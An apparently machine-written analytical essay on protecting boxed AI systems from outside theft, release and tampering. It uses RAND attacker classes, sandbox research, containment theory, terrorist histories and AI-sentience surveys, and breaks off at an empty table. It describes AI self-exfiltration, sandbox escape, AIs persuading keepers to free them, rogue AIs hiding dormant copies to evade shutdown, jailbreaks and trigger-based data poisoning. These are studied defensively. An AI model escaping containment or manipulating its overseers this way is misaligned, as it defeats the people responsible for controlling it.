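# Securing a contained AI against outsiders who would steal or free it

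## What an AI box is and how outsiders could breach it

AI containment, or AI boxing, means running an artificial intelligence in a closed computing environment that limits what it can affect and who can reach it. The idea grew out of debates about machines far more capable than people. LessWrong, a forum with a long history of such debates, describes a box as isolation from the world except for limited communication with a human liaison. Its entry lists two challenges: stopping the AI from interacting with the world, and stopping it from persuading its keepers to let it out. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) gave containment a more practical purpose, which is to let researchers safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of abilities of a person, before they fully understand it.

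In both accounts, the danger comes from the AI inside the box. People outside may also want access to it. A criminal gang could copy the AI, an admirer could release it, and a foreign intelligence service could secretly alter it. How much a box would hinder them depends on its physical components.

### The parts of a contained AI

The model weights, the learned numbers that encode what a trained AI model can do, are at the centre of the box. They are stored as very large files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, put the leading models of the time in the terabytes and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who obtains the files avoids that expense and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit. RAND priced the computing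 power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). It considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thought a thief might infer it from the weights' structure anyway.

Weights do nothing until a computer loads them and uses them to turn an input into an output. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect a model:

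- training;
- research on the trained model;
- the company's own internal use;
- a public service that customers reach over the internet;
- the premises of a separate organisation that runs the model independently.

The same model can be in several of these settings at once, so a box around one copy may protect very little. RAND warns that a thief can take a less secure copy if one exists elsewhere.

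The box also depends on the researchers who adjust the model, the engineers who maintain the servers, the guards who watch the building, and the suppliers who deliver equipment and software. Some of them can read the weights directly, while others can change something that keeps the weights safe. In security, an insider is someone who misuses authorised access, either alone or for an outsider.

The last part is the set of channels that carry information in and out. The intended ones include users' questions and the model's answers, the commands it issues to other software, the log files that record its activity, and the connections that administrators use. Babcock and colleagues add unintended ones: radio interference from the hardware, deleted files still readable in a disk's free space, and information that persists from one test to the next. An outsider could also bug a room or tamper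 with a delivery. At the middle level of its security scale, RAND calls for the developer to monitor and secure the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

### Keeping an AI in and keeping people out

A common form of box today is the sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs that might do harm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds sandboxes for AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions. In the setup described in UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the model runs outside the sandbox. When it requests to run code, the testing software, Inspect, sends the command into the sandbox and the code runs there. The accompanying guidance sorts isolation into three kinds: limits on the tools a model may use, barriers between the sandbox and its host machine, and limits on network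 access.

Those limits all apply to the AI's own actions. UK AISI's technical documentation, *Sandboxing*, explains that switching off the network inside a sandbox restricts only the processes running there, not the connections of the testing software or the model's provider. A thief who wants the weights would go to the servers that store them, so even a flawless sandbox would make the theft no harder. In 2026 UK AISI released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether AI agents can break out of sandboxes, but a good result there is no evidence about whether an outsider could break in. A sandbox does give some protection once an outsider has corrupted the AI, because the same limits still apply to whatever the AI then tries to do.

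An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks, so the AI cannot send itself out and a hacker abroad cannot log in. Babcock and colleagues discuss air gaps as a way of keeping an AI off the internet. RAND's highest security level uses the same measure against thieves, keeping weights in a completely isolated network except where the developer needs them for production use.

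An air gap is still incomplete protection. Babcock and colleagues point out that developers may create unintended connections to get around technical problems, and that an air gap does not protect the integrity of the test data or the hardware. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks. An employee with a badge can also bypass the gap, so RAND's highest security level adds transfer rules strict enough to stop even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Isolation is also expensive, because an isolated model can't serve customers over the internet.

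European rules already treat these as separate tasks. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI lists four measures under insider threats. Only one is a box in the traditional sense: providers put sandboxes around models to reduce the risk of "self-exfiltration" (a model copying itself out). Providers also vet staff and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, train people to recognise and report insiders, and check training data for signs of tampering.

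### Theft, release and tampering

Theft means that an outsider obtains a working copy of the AI, usually while the original stays in place. Suppose a criminal gang tricks an engineer into revealing a password, reaches the storage servers and copies the weights to rented machines in another country. The company's own model runs as before, but the gang now has a version it can use without the company's restrictions or monitoring. Nobody can reliably undo the theft, because although the company can change its passwords and the police may seize some of the machines, neither can establish that no other copy exists. RAND knows of at least one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the best at the time.

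Release means that someone gives a contained AI the access to the outside world that its keepers denied it. In the older literature, the AI persuades its keeper to do this, but a keeper may also act for somebody else or from conviction. For example, a technician on a night shift might come to believe that confining the AI is wrong and connect the test machine to the internet. If a colleague notices within minutes and the AI has only read web pages, pulling the cable puts things back as they were, but it can't undo messages already sent or payments already made. Babcock and colleagues expected that many AIs aware of a world beyond the test would want to influence it, for instance by copying themselves to other computers. Once a copy is running elsewhere, closing the box no longer helps, and the release is as permanent as a theft.

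Tampering means that an outsider alters or damages the AI or its safeguards without removing it. A foreign intelligence service might slip a modified component into the monitoring software so that the logs omit certain actions. The keepers can often reverse tampering if they find it, but they can't undo what the altered system has already done. RAND recommends frequently comparing a system with a "gold image", a record of its correct configuration, and Babcock and colleagues want a container that can return the hardware to a pristine state after each test. Corrupted training data is harder to deal with because it affects the weights, so the developer needs a clean earlier version or a new training run.

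One attack can include more than one of these, such as tampering to enable theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI models, describes attackers who poison training data so that a model later leaks a company's secrets when they trigger it.

### The possible attackers

Amateurs include hobbyist hackers and people who launch untargeted attacks to see which ones succeed. Criminal groups want money, which they could make from a stolen model through extortion, resale or fraud. A terrorist group might want a model's help in preparing an attack, or might want to release an AI for the damage it could do. States have strategic and military reasons, along with resources that no private group can match, such as legal cover for their agents and the power to intercept communications. Insiders may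 act out of grievance, greed or fear, and some act because an outsider has recruited them. Sympathisers would free an AI for its own sake, or publish its weights in the belief that no company should control them.

RAND used expert interviews to help sort attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the resources behind a single operation. It also defined a security level to match each class. Both scales appear unchanged in the 2026 report.

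| Attacker class | Roughly comparable operation | Security level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but significant access | SL3: likely stops syndicates and insiders |
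| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 specialists in various fields, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4: likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

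RAND expects SL1 to SL4 systems to work in most cases, but says only that someone could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations to which they give the highest priority.

The classes differ largely in what a defender has to assume. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not fixed, so installing every available update gives no protection against it. RAND tells defenders to assume from SL3 upwards that attackers may have zero-days or other unexpected access, and at SL4 that they have many. It asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one unknown flaw does not open the whole system. The scale covers insiders only from SL3 upwards, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company that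 has only met SL2.

RAND designed its security levels around the theft of weights and did not study the integrity of the model. A high level is therefore weaker evidence of protection against release or tampering, although many of the same measures, such as restricting who can access the system, would hinder all three. RAND has no separate class for sympathisers, but one working from home would probably count as OC1, and one on the research staff as OC3.

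RAND places "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3, alongside well-known criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and below the routine operations of capable states. A small terrorist cell with one competent hacker and a few thousand dollars would fit OC2 better. A group that borrowed a government's experts and infrastructure could move up to OC4, because RAND ranks the operation rather than the organisation behind it. RAND defines outside groups in OC3 by their computer specialists, money and infrastructure, not by their readiness to use violence, though its list of attacks includes armed break-ins.

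RAND's OC3 class of attackers includes both a skilled team with no prior access and an employee with access but little else. RAND acknowledges that this is its most mixed class, and explains that defending against each member takes a comparable investment even where the specific measures differ. RAND also lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates among the ways to reach a model's weights. A terrorist group that succeeded with any of these would have both the team's skills and the employee's access.

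## Arguments about outsiders in the theory of AI containment

RAND's attacker classes come from computer security. The theory of AI containment developed separately, and people writing about it have mostly considered a single opponent, the contained AI. They mention outsiders only in scattered sentences and paragraphs, but these are enough to build some arguments about them using simple probability.

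### Where outsiders appear

Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, define confinement as preventing an AI from exchanging information with the outside world, openly or covertly, unless a "confinement authority" allows it. Any unauthorized exchange counts as an escape. They suggest asking the AI only "safe questions", whose answers a person could check without its help. For example, a scientist with two possible cancer cures, each needing three years of work, could ask which to try first, and a bad answer would at worst delay the cure.

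They do not discuss theft, hostile outsiders or physical security. Under their definition, a theft would not count as an escape, because a thief who copies the weights from a disk takes the AI out of the box without the AI communicating with anyone. The definition also relies on a trustworthy confinement authority. An insider who held that authority could let the AI out without breaking the protocol.

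Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed the proposals of the time. They accept that an AGI could give the group controlling it overwhelming military, economic or political power, but they concentrate on AGIs that cause harm even though their owners mean well, so they don't discuss hostile outsiders. They do expect some owners to free their own AIs, for profit, in desperation or on moral grounds. They come closest to discussing theft in a passage on uploads, hypothetical copies of human minds running on computers. An attacker who seized an upload's hardware could replace the upload with a mind loyal to the attacker, perhaps without anyone noticing. They don't consider the same attack on a boxed AI, which would be a severe case of tampering.

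The container that Babcock and colleagues proposed in 2016 is also designed to hold against the AI inside it. They suggest test exercises in which a security researcher takes the AI's place and tries to do what it could do, but no one plays an outsider trying to break in. An attacker can reach the outer protective layers only after breaking the inner ones. An outsider would encounter the layers in the opposite order, and one who went straight to the storage servers might bypass them all.

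A year later, in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, the same researchers (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) warned that an employee could release an AI for ideological reasons, that outside parties could undermine the containment, and that a laboratory with a working prototype would probably attract spies. Yet their threat model, which sets out what the container must withstand, covers only the AI's motives and abilities. They offer no specific defence against spies, though some of their ideas would help. Few people need to work with the AI directly, so a laboratory could screen and train them carefully. It could also put the data centre somewhere very inaccessible, but they class that as "heavy" containment, which they expect competing developers to reject as too costly.

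In the best-known experiment in this literature, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI and persuaded people playing its keepers to let him out, even though they had a financial incentive to refuse. Babcock and colleagues report that others repeated the result, and they take it as a warning about clever AIs. It is also relevant to outsiders, because the persuader was human every time and a human recruiter might manage the same thing. These were informal role-plays in which the keepers knew that no real AI would get out, so the results give little idea of how often a real keeper would give in.

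In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) criticise researchers for developing containment mechanisms in isolation from one another. They call this stovepiping and argue that it leaves weaknesses that no mechanism covers. The human attackers in their paper target the narrow AI of the time, for instance with hidden voice commands that people can't understand but voice assistants obey. They don't discuss theft or physical security, but their criticism would apply to a laboratory where one team builds the sandbox, another protects the servers, and neither protects the copy on a researcher's test machine.

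Only one of these works has a paragraph on theft. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, gathers more than 50 containment ideas into four levels modelled on the defences of a nuclear power plant:

- designing the AI to be safe;
- monitoring it and shutting it down if it turns against its owners;
- isolating it from the world;
- last-resort measures against an AI that has already got out.

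In discussing isolation, he warns that an employee or enemy spies could steal the AI's code. He suggests making the AI check in constantly with a remote server, running it on an unusual computer, or designing it to recognise its rightful owners. He considers the unusual computer weak protection because one computer can imitate another. He says little about physical security beyond noting that some military sites, such as those with nuclear launch computers, are well protected and that secrets have still leaked. He also wants a rule that no single person may let the AI out, and a ban on operators carrying disks in or out.

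Turchin borrows nuclear plants' protections against accidents: control rods, emergency cooling, a concrete shell and distance from cities. His model leaves out the fences, armed guards and staff vetting that real plants also have. One of his last-resort measures is to keep a copy of the AI's source code at a remote location so that its owners could launch a second AI to stop the first, but this would give thieves another copy to steal.

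### Whether theft amounts to release

Turchin worries that a thief would take the code "without any protection". This suggests that stealing an AI amounts to releasing it. Most of a box's safeguards are in the AI's surroundings, such as the network limits, the monitoring software and the staff who watch the logs. A copy on a thief's computer has none of them. Turchin's list of off-switches includes a remotely controlled power plug, a shutdown when no human confirmation arrives within an hour, and a bomb beside the hardware, but none of these would stop a copy in another country.

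A stolen copy of an AI would keep some of its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the weights contain the results of that training. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, and can write a program that runs them without checking with a remote server. Removing these safeguards may take the thief some time and skill, but the thief can work undisturbed.

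A thief would not necessarily want to set a stolen copy of the AI free. A foreign intelligence service would want to keep the copy secret, and might run it on its own isolated network. A criminal gang planning online fraud would probably connect it to the internet immediately. Theft therefore gives someone else the power to release the AI. If s is the probability of a theft and r is the probability that the thief then gives the copy outside access, theft adds roughly s × r to the risk of release. Treating theft as release means setting r to 1, which is about right for a sympathiser but too high for a cautious state, although the state's own containment could also fail.

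The thief also needs somewhere to run the copy. Turchin suggests running the AI on the world's largest supercomputer, so that no other machine could hold it. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the opposite situation, a "hardware overhang", in which there is enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies by the time someone writes the software. Current models seem closer to the overhang, since RAND estimates that they cost little to run.

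Emergency planners have given little thought to a stolen AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses a definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Under that definition, control is lost when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. He divides the extremely costly cases into two types:

| Type of incident | What happens | Recommended response |
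|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | An AI intentionally works to undermine human control | Escalating measures, which officials authorise step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone |
| Accidental | People become too dependent on AI, or AI systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise | Circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs prepared in advance and designed for a quick reset |

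The adversary in this scheme is always the AI, and there is no category for a human thief or sympathiser. A stolen model that obeys its thief doesn't meet the definition, because the thief controls it. A theft would meet the definition only if the thief also lost control, and an outsider could then make the response harder. Gruetzemacher worries that a rogue AI might hide dormant copies of itself and restart when the authorities relax their emergency measures. A person who had kept a copy of the weights could also restart it, without any planning by the AI.

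### How small yearly risks add up

Turchin points out that the risk of failure grows with the number of boxes, the number of uses and time, and concludes that confinement must eventually fail. A short formula shows how this applies to break-ins.

Suppose that several sites hold a copy of an AI, that each has the same probability q of a breach in any one year, and that breaches are independent of each other. A site gets through one year safely with probability 1 - q. For n sites to get through t years, that has to happen nt times in a row. The probability of at least one breach is therefore

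P = 1 - (1 - q)^(nt)

If each of five sites has a 2% risk of a breach every year, the chance of no breach in ten years is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. A single site would have an 18% risk over the same decade. If a breach means theft, a single one defeats containment, because nobody can reliably recall a stolen copy.

Real sites are unlikely to be independent, since they tend to buy the same software and hire from the same pool of people. In the extreme case, the same flaw opens all five sites in the same year or none of them. The five then behave like one site, and the probability of at least one breach falls from 64% to 18%. The average number of breaches stays the same, but they happen together. This makes a first theft less likely, but it also leaves operators less able to rely on one site to keep working while another is under attack.

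Correlation between the layers of protection at a single site makes the site less secure. Turchin calculates that if four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four will fail together only one time in 10,000. He also imagines about 30 measures so weak that each fails nine times out of ten, and still gets a total failure rate of about 4%. Both results assume that the failures are independent. If one administrator's password opens all four layers, and attackers obtain it one time in ten, the site fails one time in ten, which is 1,000 times as often as Turchin calculated. Turchin acknowledges that a sufficiently powerful AI might get through every layer or find a way around them, and a capable intelligence service might do the same.

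An outsider may also face far fewer than 30 measures, because many of the 30 restrict only the AI. If just five protected the weights from a thief, and each failed nine times out of ten, the thief would succeed 59% of the time.

The yearly risk would also change over a decade. Defenders learn from attempted break-ins and fix flaws as they find them. Such flaws are common. Babcock and colleagues found that researchers had discovered critical vulnerabilities in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product within the previous two years. Attackers learn as well. Suppose again that the risk starts at 2% at each of five independent sites. If it falls by a fifth every year, the chance of at least one breach in ten years is 36%, and it stays below 40% however long the sites operate. If it rises by a fifth every year, the ten-year chance is 93%. A breach is therefore not inevitable if defenders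 keep improving quickly enough.

Thieves can also target the least secure copy, as RAND warns. A successful theft creates a sixth site, which the original keepers do not control and may not know about.

### When one holder can decide for everyone

A release can also happen without a break-in. Suppose that ten organisations hold copies of the same AI, and that each could release it alone. All of them want what is best for the world, and each makes its own estimate of whether release would do more good than harm. If release would be harmful, nine may judge correctly and keep the AI contained, but the tenth will still release it if its estimate is too optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The outcome depends on the most optimistic member of the group, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose estimate is badly wrong.

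The risk of a wrongful release grows with the number of holders in the same way as the risk of a break-in. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding in favour of release, one holder poses a 5% risk and ten pose a risk of about 40%, even if none of them is malicious or careless.

The curse is weaker if the holders share evidence and discuss it, because their mistakes are then less independent. It also applies only when release would be harmful; if release would do good, having more holders makes the good outcome more likely. Wrongly opening the box is still harder to correct than wrongly keeping it shut, because a holder can always open it later but may not be able to close it again.

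One remedy is to require more than one approval, as Turchin's rule against letting a single person open the box is meant to do. If any two of the ten holders had to agree, the risk in the example would fall from 40% to about 9%. Such a rule works well inside one laboratory, but it is much harder to impose on rival companies or governments, and a thief can ignore it. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly write that people can't trust everyone to contain their AIs responsibly, and that confinement would be a general solution only if every successful AGI project adopted it, at least until safe AGIs existed. Theft makes this harder because it adds holders who have already broken rules.

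The curse may understate the risk, because it assumes that everyone is trying to do what is best. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a person close to death who frees a dangerous AI for a small chance of rescue. Someone who cared mainly about their own survival could do this even if they judged the danger to others correctly.

### Holding for a limited time

These arguments are less worrying if a box only has to work for a while, which is how most writers on containment see it. Yampolskiy and Fox call boxing a stopgap. Babcock and colleagues say it is not a long-term solution, and want to use it to test AIs while developers give them more robust safety properties, such as a willingness to let people correct them.

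Turchin gives an example in which people consult a very capable AI only 1,000 times, on problems that nothing simpler can solve, and each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error. The chance of getting through all 1,000 uses safely is about 90%. The box therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and a combination of fragile measures might be enough.

Limiting the number of uses protects better against accidents than against theft, because a thief can copy a model from a disk even when nobody is using it. The risk from outsiders therefore depends on how long the weights exist and in how many places. In the earlier example, keeping the AI at five sites for two years instead of ten reduces the risk from 64% to 18%. But the keepers would have to delete every copy at the end, including backups, or wait until the model was no longer worth stealing. An attacker who knew the deadline could also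 concentrate its efforts before then, which would raise the yearly risk.

A thief has no reason to respect the keepers' limit on using the AI. If someone steals Turchin's AI and uses it 10,000 times, with a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. Turchin admits that successful boxing may also favour less careful developers, because a boxed AI can't stop anyone else from building an unsafe one. The limit gives the keepers useful time only if they have something safer ready when it ends and no one else has a copy by then.

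### The missing number

All the break-in calculations depend on q, the yearly probability of a breach at one site. The 2% in the example is an assumption. So are Turchin's failure rates for layers and measures, and they concern an AI trying to get out. Small differences in q lead to very different conclusions, as the formula shows for five independent sites:

| Yearly risk at each site (q) | At least one breach in two years | At least one breach in ten years |
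|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99% |

Keeping the AI at five sites for a decade could be reasonable if the top row is right, but even two years would be too long if the bottom row is right. Keeping the ten-year risk at five sites below 10% would require a q of about 0.2% or less. The containment literature doesn't show which row is right, and the answer would depend on whether the attacker is an amateur hacker or a major intelligence service.

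A good safety record would take a long time to show that a contained AI is secure against outsiders. Even if the yearly risk of a breach were almost 6% at each site, five sites would have about a one in twenty chance of going ten years without one. The record could also be wrong, because the keepers may never notice that someone has copied the weights.

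## Who might steal or free an AI: terrorist histories, surveys and attacks

The yearly probability of a breach depends partly on how many people attempt one and what they want. Someone who wants to use an AI has to copy it, whereas someone who objects to its confinement may only need to let it out.

| Motive | What the person or group wants | Likely act |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon | An AI that obeys the group and helps it attack others | Theft |
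| Apocalypse | An AI that nobody controls | Release, or theft as a step towards it |
| Sympathy for the AI | Freedom or survival for an AI that they think confinement wrongs | Release, or copying the weights before the owner deletes them |
| Money | Ransom, resale or fraud | Theft |
| Persuasion by the AI | Whatever the AI has led the person to want | Release |

These motives can mix. A criminal gang could sell a stolen copy to a terrorist group, and a keeper who releases the AI because it promised wealth is moved by greed as well as persuasion. The difference between stealing an AI and freeing it matters for defence, since better locks on the storage servers would hinder a thief but not a keeper with the authority to connect the test machine to a network.

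### Who would want an AI that nobody controls

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) identified three kinds of belief that could plausibly lead a group to seek the end of humanity or civilisation. Some groups think that a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin, and many of their followers expect a chosen few to survive. Extreme environmentalists want to rid nature of people. Strong negative utilitarians, who put the reduction of suffering above everything else, could conclude that ending human life would be a kindness, though no violent group had openly adopted this view.

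An uncontrolled AI would serve most of these aims badly. It might not spare the chosen few, and it might destroy the forests and animals that the environmentalists want to save. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill everyone except a small band of revolutionaries who would repopulate the Earth, so it needed a planet that could still support life. Releasing an AI would suit people who accept that everyone may die, themselves included, or who mistakenly expect the AI to share their beliefs. Other apocalyptic groups would probably want a weapon they can aim, as ordinary terrorists do.

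### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, combined apocalyptic aims with money and scientific training. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum had to start the coming apocalypse and that he would emerge as a new Christ. US Senate investigators estimated that the sect had about $1 billion in assets in the mid-1990s. It had some 10,000 followers in Japan and claimed many more in Russia. Its recruits included university-trained chemists, physicists and doctors.

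After failing to win seats in the Japanese parliament, Aum sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, it also sought a device for causing earthquakes. Members asked about nuclear weapons in Russia, and the sect bought a sheep station in Western Australia where it hoped to mine uranium. The encyclopedia article *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction* describes the sect's nuclear interest as preliminary.

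The biological programme got further but injured nobody. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* recounts that the sect set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, made large amounts of botulinum toxin, and sprayed it from trucks near US military bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament. The toxin was harmless, and the attacks went unnoticed. In 1993 Aum released anthrax spores over a neighbourhood, where some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell. Genetic tests later matched the spores to a strain vets use as a vaccine.

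Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. That year it also used VX, another nerve agent, in assassination attempts. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Aum had built a factory to produce sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked as intended. The sect made the Tokyo batch in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

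In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues examined the difficulties behind this record. They interviewed key members of the sect, including some on death row, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas biology requires a "hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, similarly concluded that the sect's impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation were not enough to produce a biological weapon that could kill on a large scale.

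Al-Qaeda had less scientific expertise, but it also looked for nuclear material. A former member, Jamal al-Fadl, testified in a New York court in 2001 that he had helped try to buy uranium in Sudan for $1.5 million in the early 1990s. He did not know whether the sale went through. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan, but al-Qaeda lost its base there after the American invasion later that year. There is no public evidence that the group ever had enough material for a bomb.

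### Which obstacles would protect an AI

Both groups lacked rare materials. Uranium is hard to produce, and stealing it leaves the owner with less. Model weights can be copied without the owner losing them, so a group needs access only once, and it could rent the computing power to run them. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that the scarcer the resources a future weapon requires, the harder it will be for terrorists to obtain. If a superintelligence needed an enormous data centre, they would worry more about a radicalised computer scientist already working in one.

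The need for tacit skill, which people learn through practice and not from instructions, would hinder a group more in stealing an AI than in running it. Engineers can run a stolen model by following published procedures that many people already know, which makes the task more like Aum's chemistry. Breaking into a well-defended network is closer to its biology, because intruders have to adapt to systems they have never seen. RAND nevertheless puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3, and a group could avoid much of the difficulty by recruiting an employee or becoming a supplier. In 2000 Japanese police found that software companies linked to Aum had written programs for government agencies, including the Defence Agency, often as subcontractors unknown to the customer. There is no public evidence that Aum used these contracts for sabotage, but a supplier to an AI company could gain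 similar access.

Secrecy would also be a smaller problem for a digital thief, because copying a file doesn't require the buildings, bulk chemicals and large staff that could have drawn the police to Aum. But running a very large model for months is more conspicuous than copying it, especially on rented machines, and a group in hiding can't easily ask specialists for help when something goes wrong.

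A few of the world's eight billion people will want to end it, but Kallenborn and Ackerman find some comfort in the fact that most ways of trying require several people who share an ideology. Releasing a contained AI, however, may take only one employee with the right access. Turchin's rule that no single person may open the box therefore has a second use, because it forces a would-be liberator to find an accomplice. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect that removing a superintelligence's safeguards would take some technical understanding, but doubt that this would be unusual even among small cells. They still judged terrorists extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, and noted that nobody had yet built a superintelligence for them to use.

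Violent groups already use AI they don't have to steal. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) describes Islamic State supporters who shared guides to AI content generators, and far-right networks that obtained bomb-making instructions from "jailbroken" models, whose restrictions users had bypassed. Researchers got five major AI platforms to produce content endorsing violence in more than half of their attempts. A group that can get what it needs this way has little reason to risk stealing a contained model unless that model can do much more.

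### People who think confinement wrongs the AI

There is little historical evidence on sympathy for AI as a motive, because until recently hardly anyone thought that an existing AI could suffer. The Sentience Institute, an American think tank, has run surveys on AI, morality and sentience since 2021. In the 2023 survey of 1,169 US adults, conducted between April and June, one in five believed that some AI was already sentient and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI (Pauketat and Manoli, 2024).

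The institute repeated the survey in November and December 2024 with two separate samples of US adults. The polling company Ipsos recruited 1,099 people to match the population in age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Another 1,510 came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared the answers:

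| Question | Sample | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do sentient robots or AIs exist? | Ipsos | 17% | 45% | 38% |
| | Prolific | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| Are sentient robots or AIs possible? | Ipsos | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| | Prolific | 41% | 25% | 34% |

The two samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's questions. The Prolific participants were more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, but these differences did not reliably explain the gap. AI company staff presumably resemble the Prolific sample more closely in education and experience, which would suggest that they include fewer believers than the public does. That is a guess, since neither sample was designed to represent AI company staff.

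In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 researchers and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public in 2025. Both groups tended to reject the idea that AI could be creative, but only 32% of the practitioners strongly rejected it, compared with 74% of the public. However, someone can think an AI is creative without thinking that it suffers. Loakman and Lin recruited respondents, most of them European, through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site. With so few practitioners and no random selection, the survey can't show how many employees of a leading laboratory would sympathise with an AI.

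Believing that an AI is sentient is also very different from wanting to free it. The 38% who supported legal rights were asked about sentient AI, and many of them may think that no current system is sentient. Concern can even lead people to oppose creating sentient AI, and 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing it. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) adds that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things. It also warns that giving AI a right to continued existence could eventually endanger people. Such a right would conflict with any plan to contain an AI for a limited time and then delete it, and a sympathiser might copy the weights to prevent the deletion.

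Suppose 2,000 employees have enough access to release a model, and 17% of them, the same share as in the Ipsos sample, believe it is sentient. If each of these 340 believers has an independent one in 1,000 chance of acting on the belief, the chance that at least one does is about 29%. If each has a one in 100,000 chance, that falls to about 0.3%. The surveys help estimate the share of believers but not their willingness to act, and the result depends mostly on that willingness.

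Well-known campaigns on behalf of AI models have used public pressure. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested under the slogan #keep4o, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. Most protesters wanted to keep talking to a familiar model through OpenAI's service, though some later called on the company to publish the model's weights, which would end its containment without a theft.

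In an earlier case, in 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine declared that the company's LaMDA language model was sentient. He published conversations with it, and Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Loakman and Lin call this one of the first notable times someone with expertise made such a claim. Lemoine was both a sympathiser and an insider, but he went to the press and did not try to release the model.

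### People whom the AI has persuaded

An AI could create its own sympathisers. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists arguments that an AI might try on a keeper, none of which requires the keeper to believe that the AI suffers. The AI could offer wealth and power, claim that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases, or predict a disaster and then say that it could have prevented it.

The same page describes Yudkowsky's five role-plays and 26 by Justin Corwin, who also played the AI and persuaded many, but not all, of his guards to let him out. Yudkowsky's participants had approached him, which may have made them unusual, but Corwin approached his participants himself.

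Some evidence suggests that real chatbots can influence people's actions, even without a plan to do so. Veilleux-Lepage cites a New York Times investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Over 30 of them reported clinical crises linked to chatbots, such as psychotic episodes. One psychiatrist had evaluated two people in violent felony cases in which a chatbot had reinforced their delusions beforehand. None of these people is described as trying to free an AI. Only a few people talk to a contained model, but one available to millions of users will reach some who are already vulnerable.

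### Attacks on AI companies and data centres

People have attacked the AI industry physically, and their stated aim has been to stop it. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, assembled a timeline of recent attacks and plots:

| Date | Target | What happened | Stated or apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
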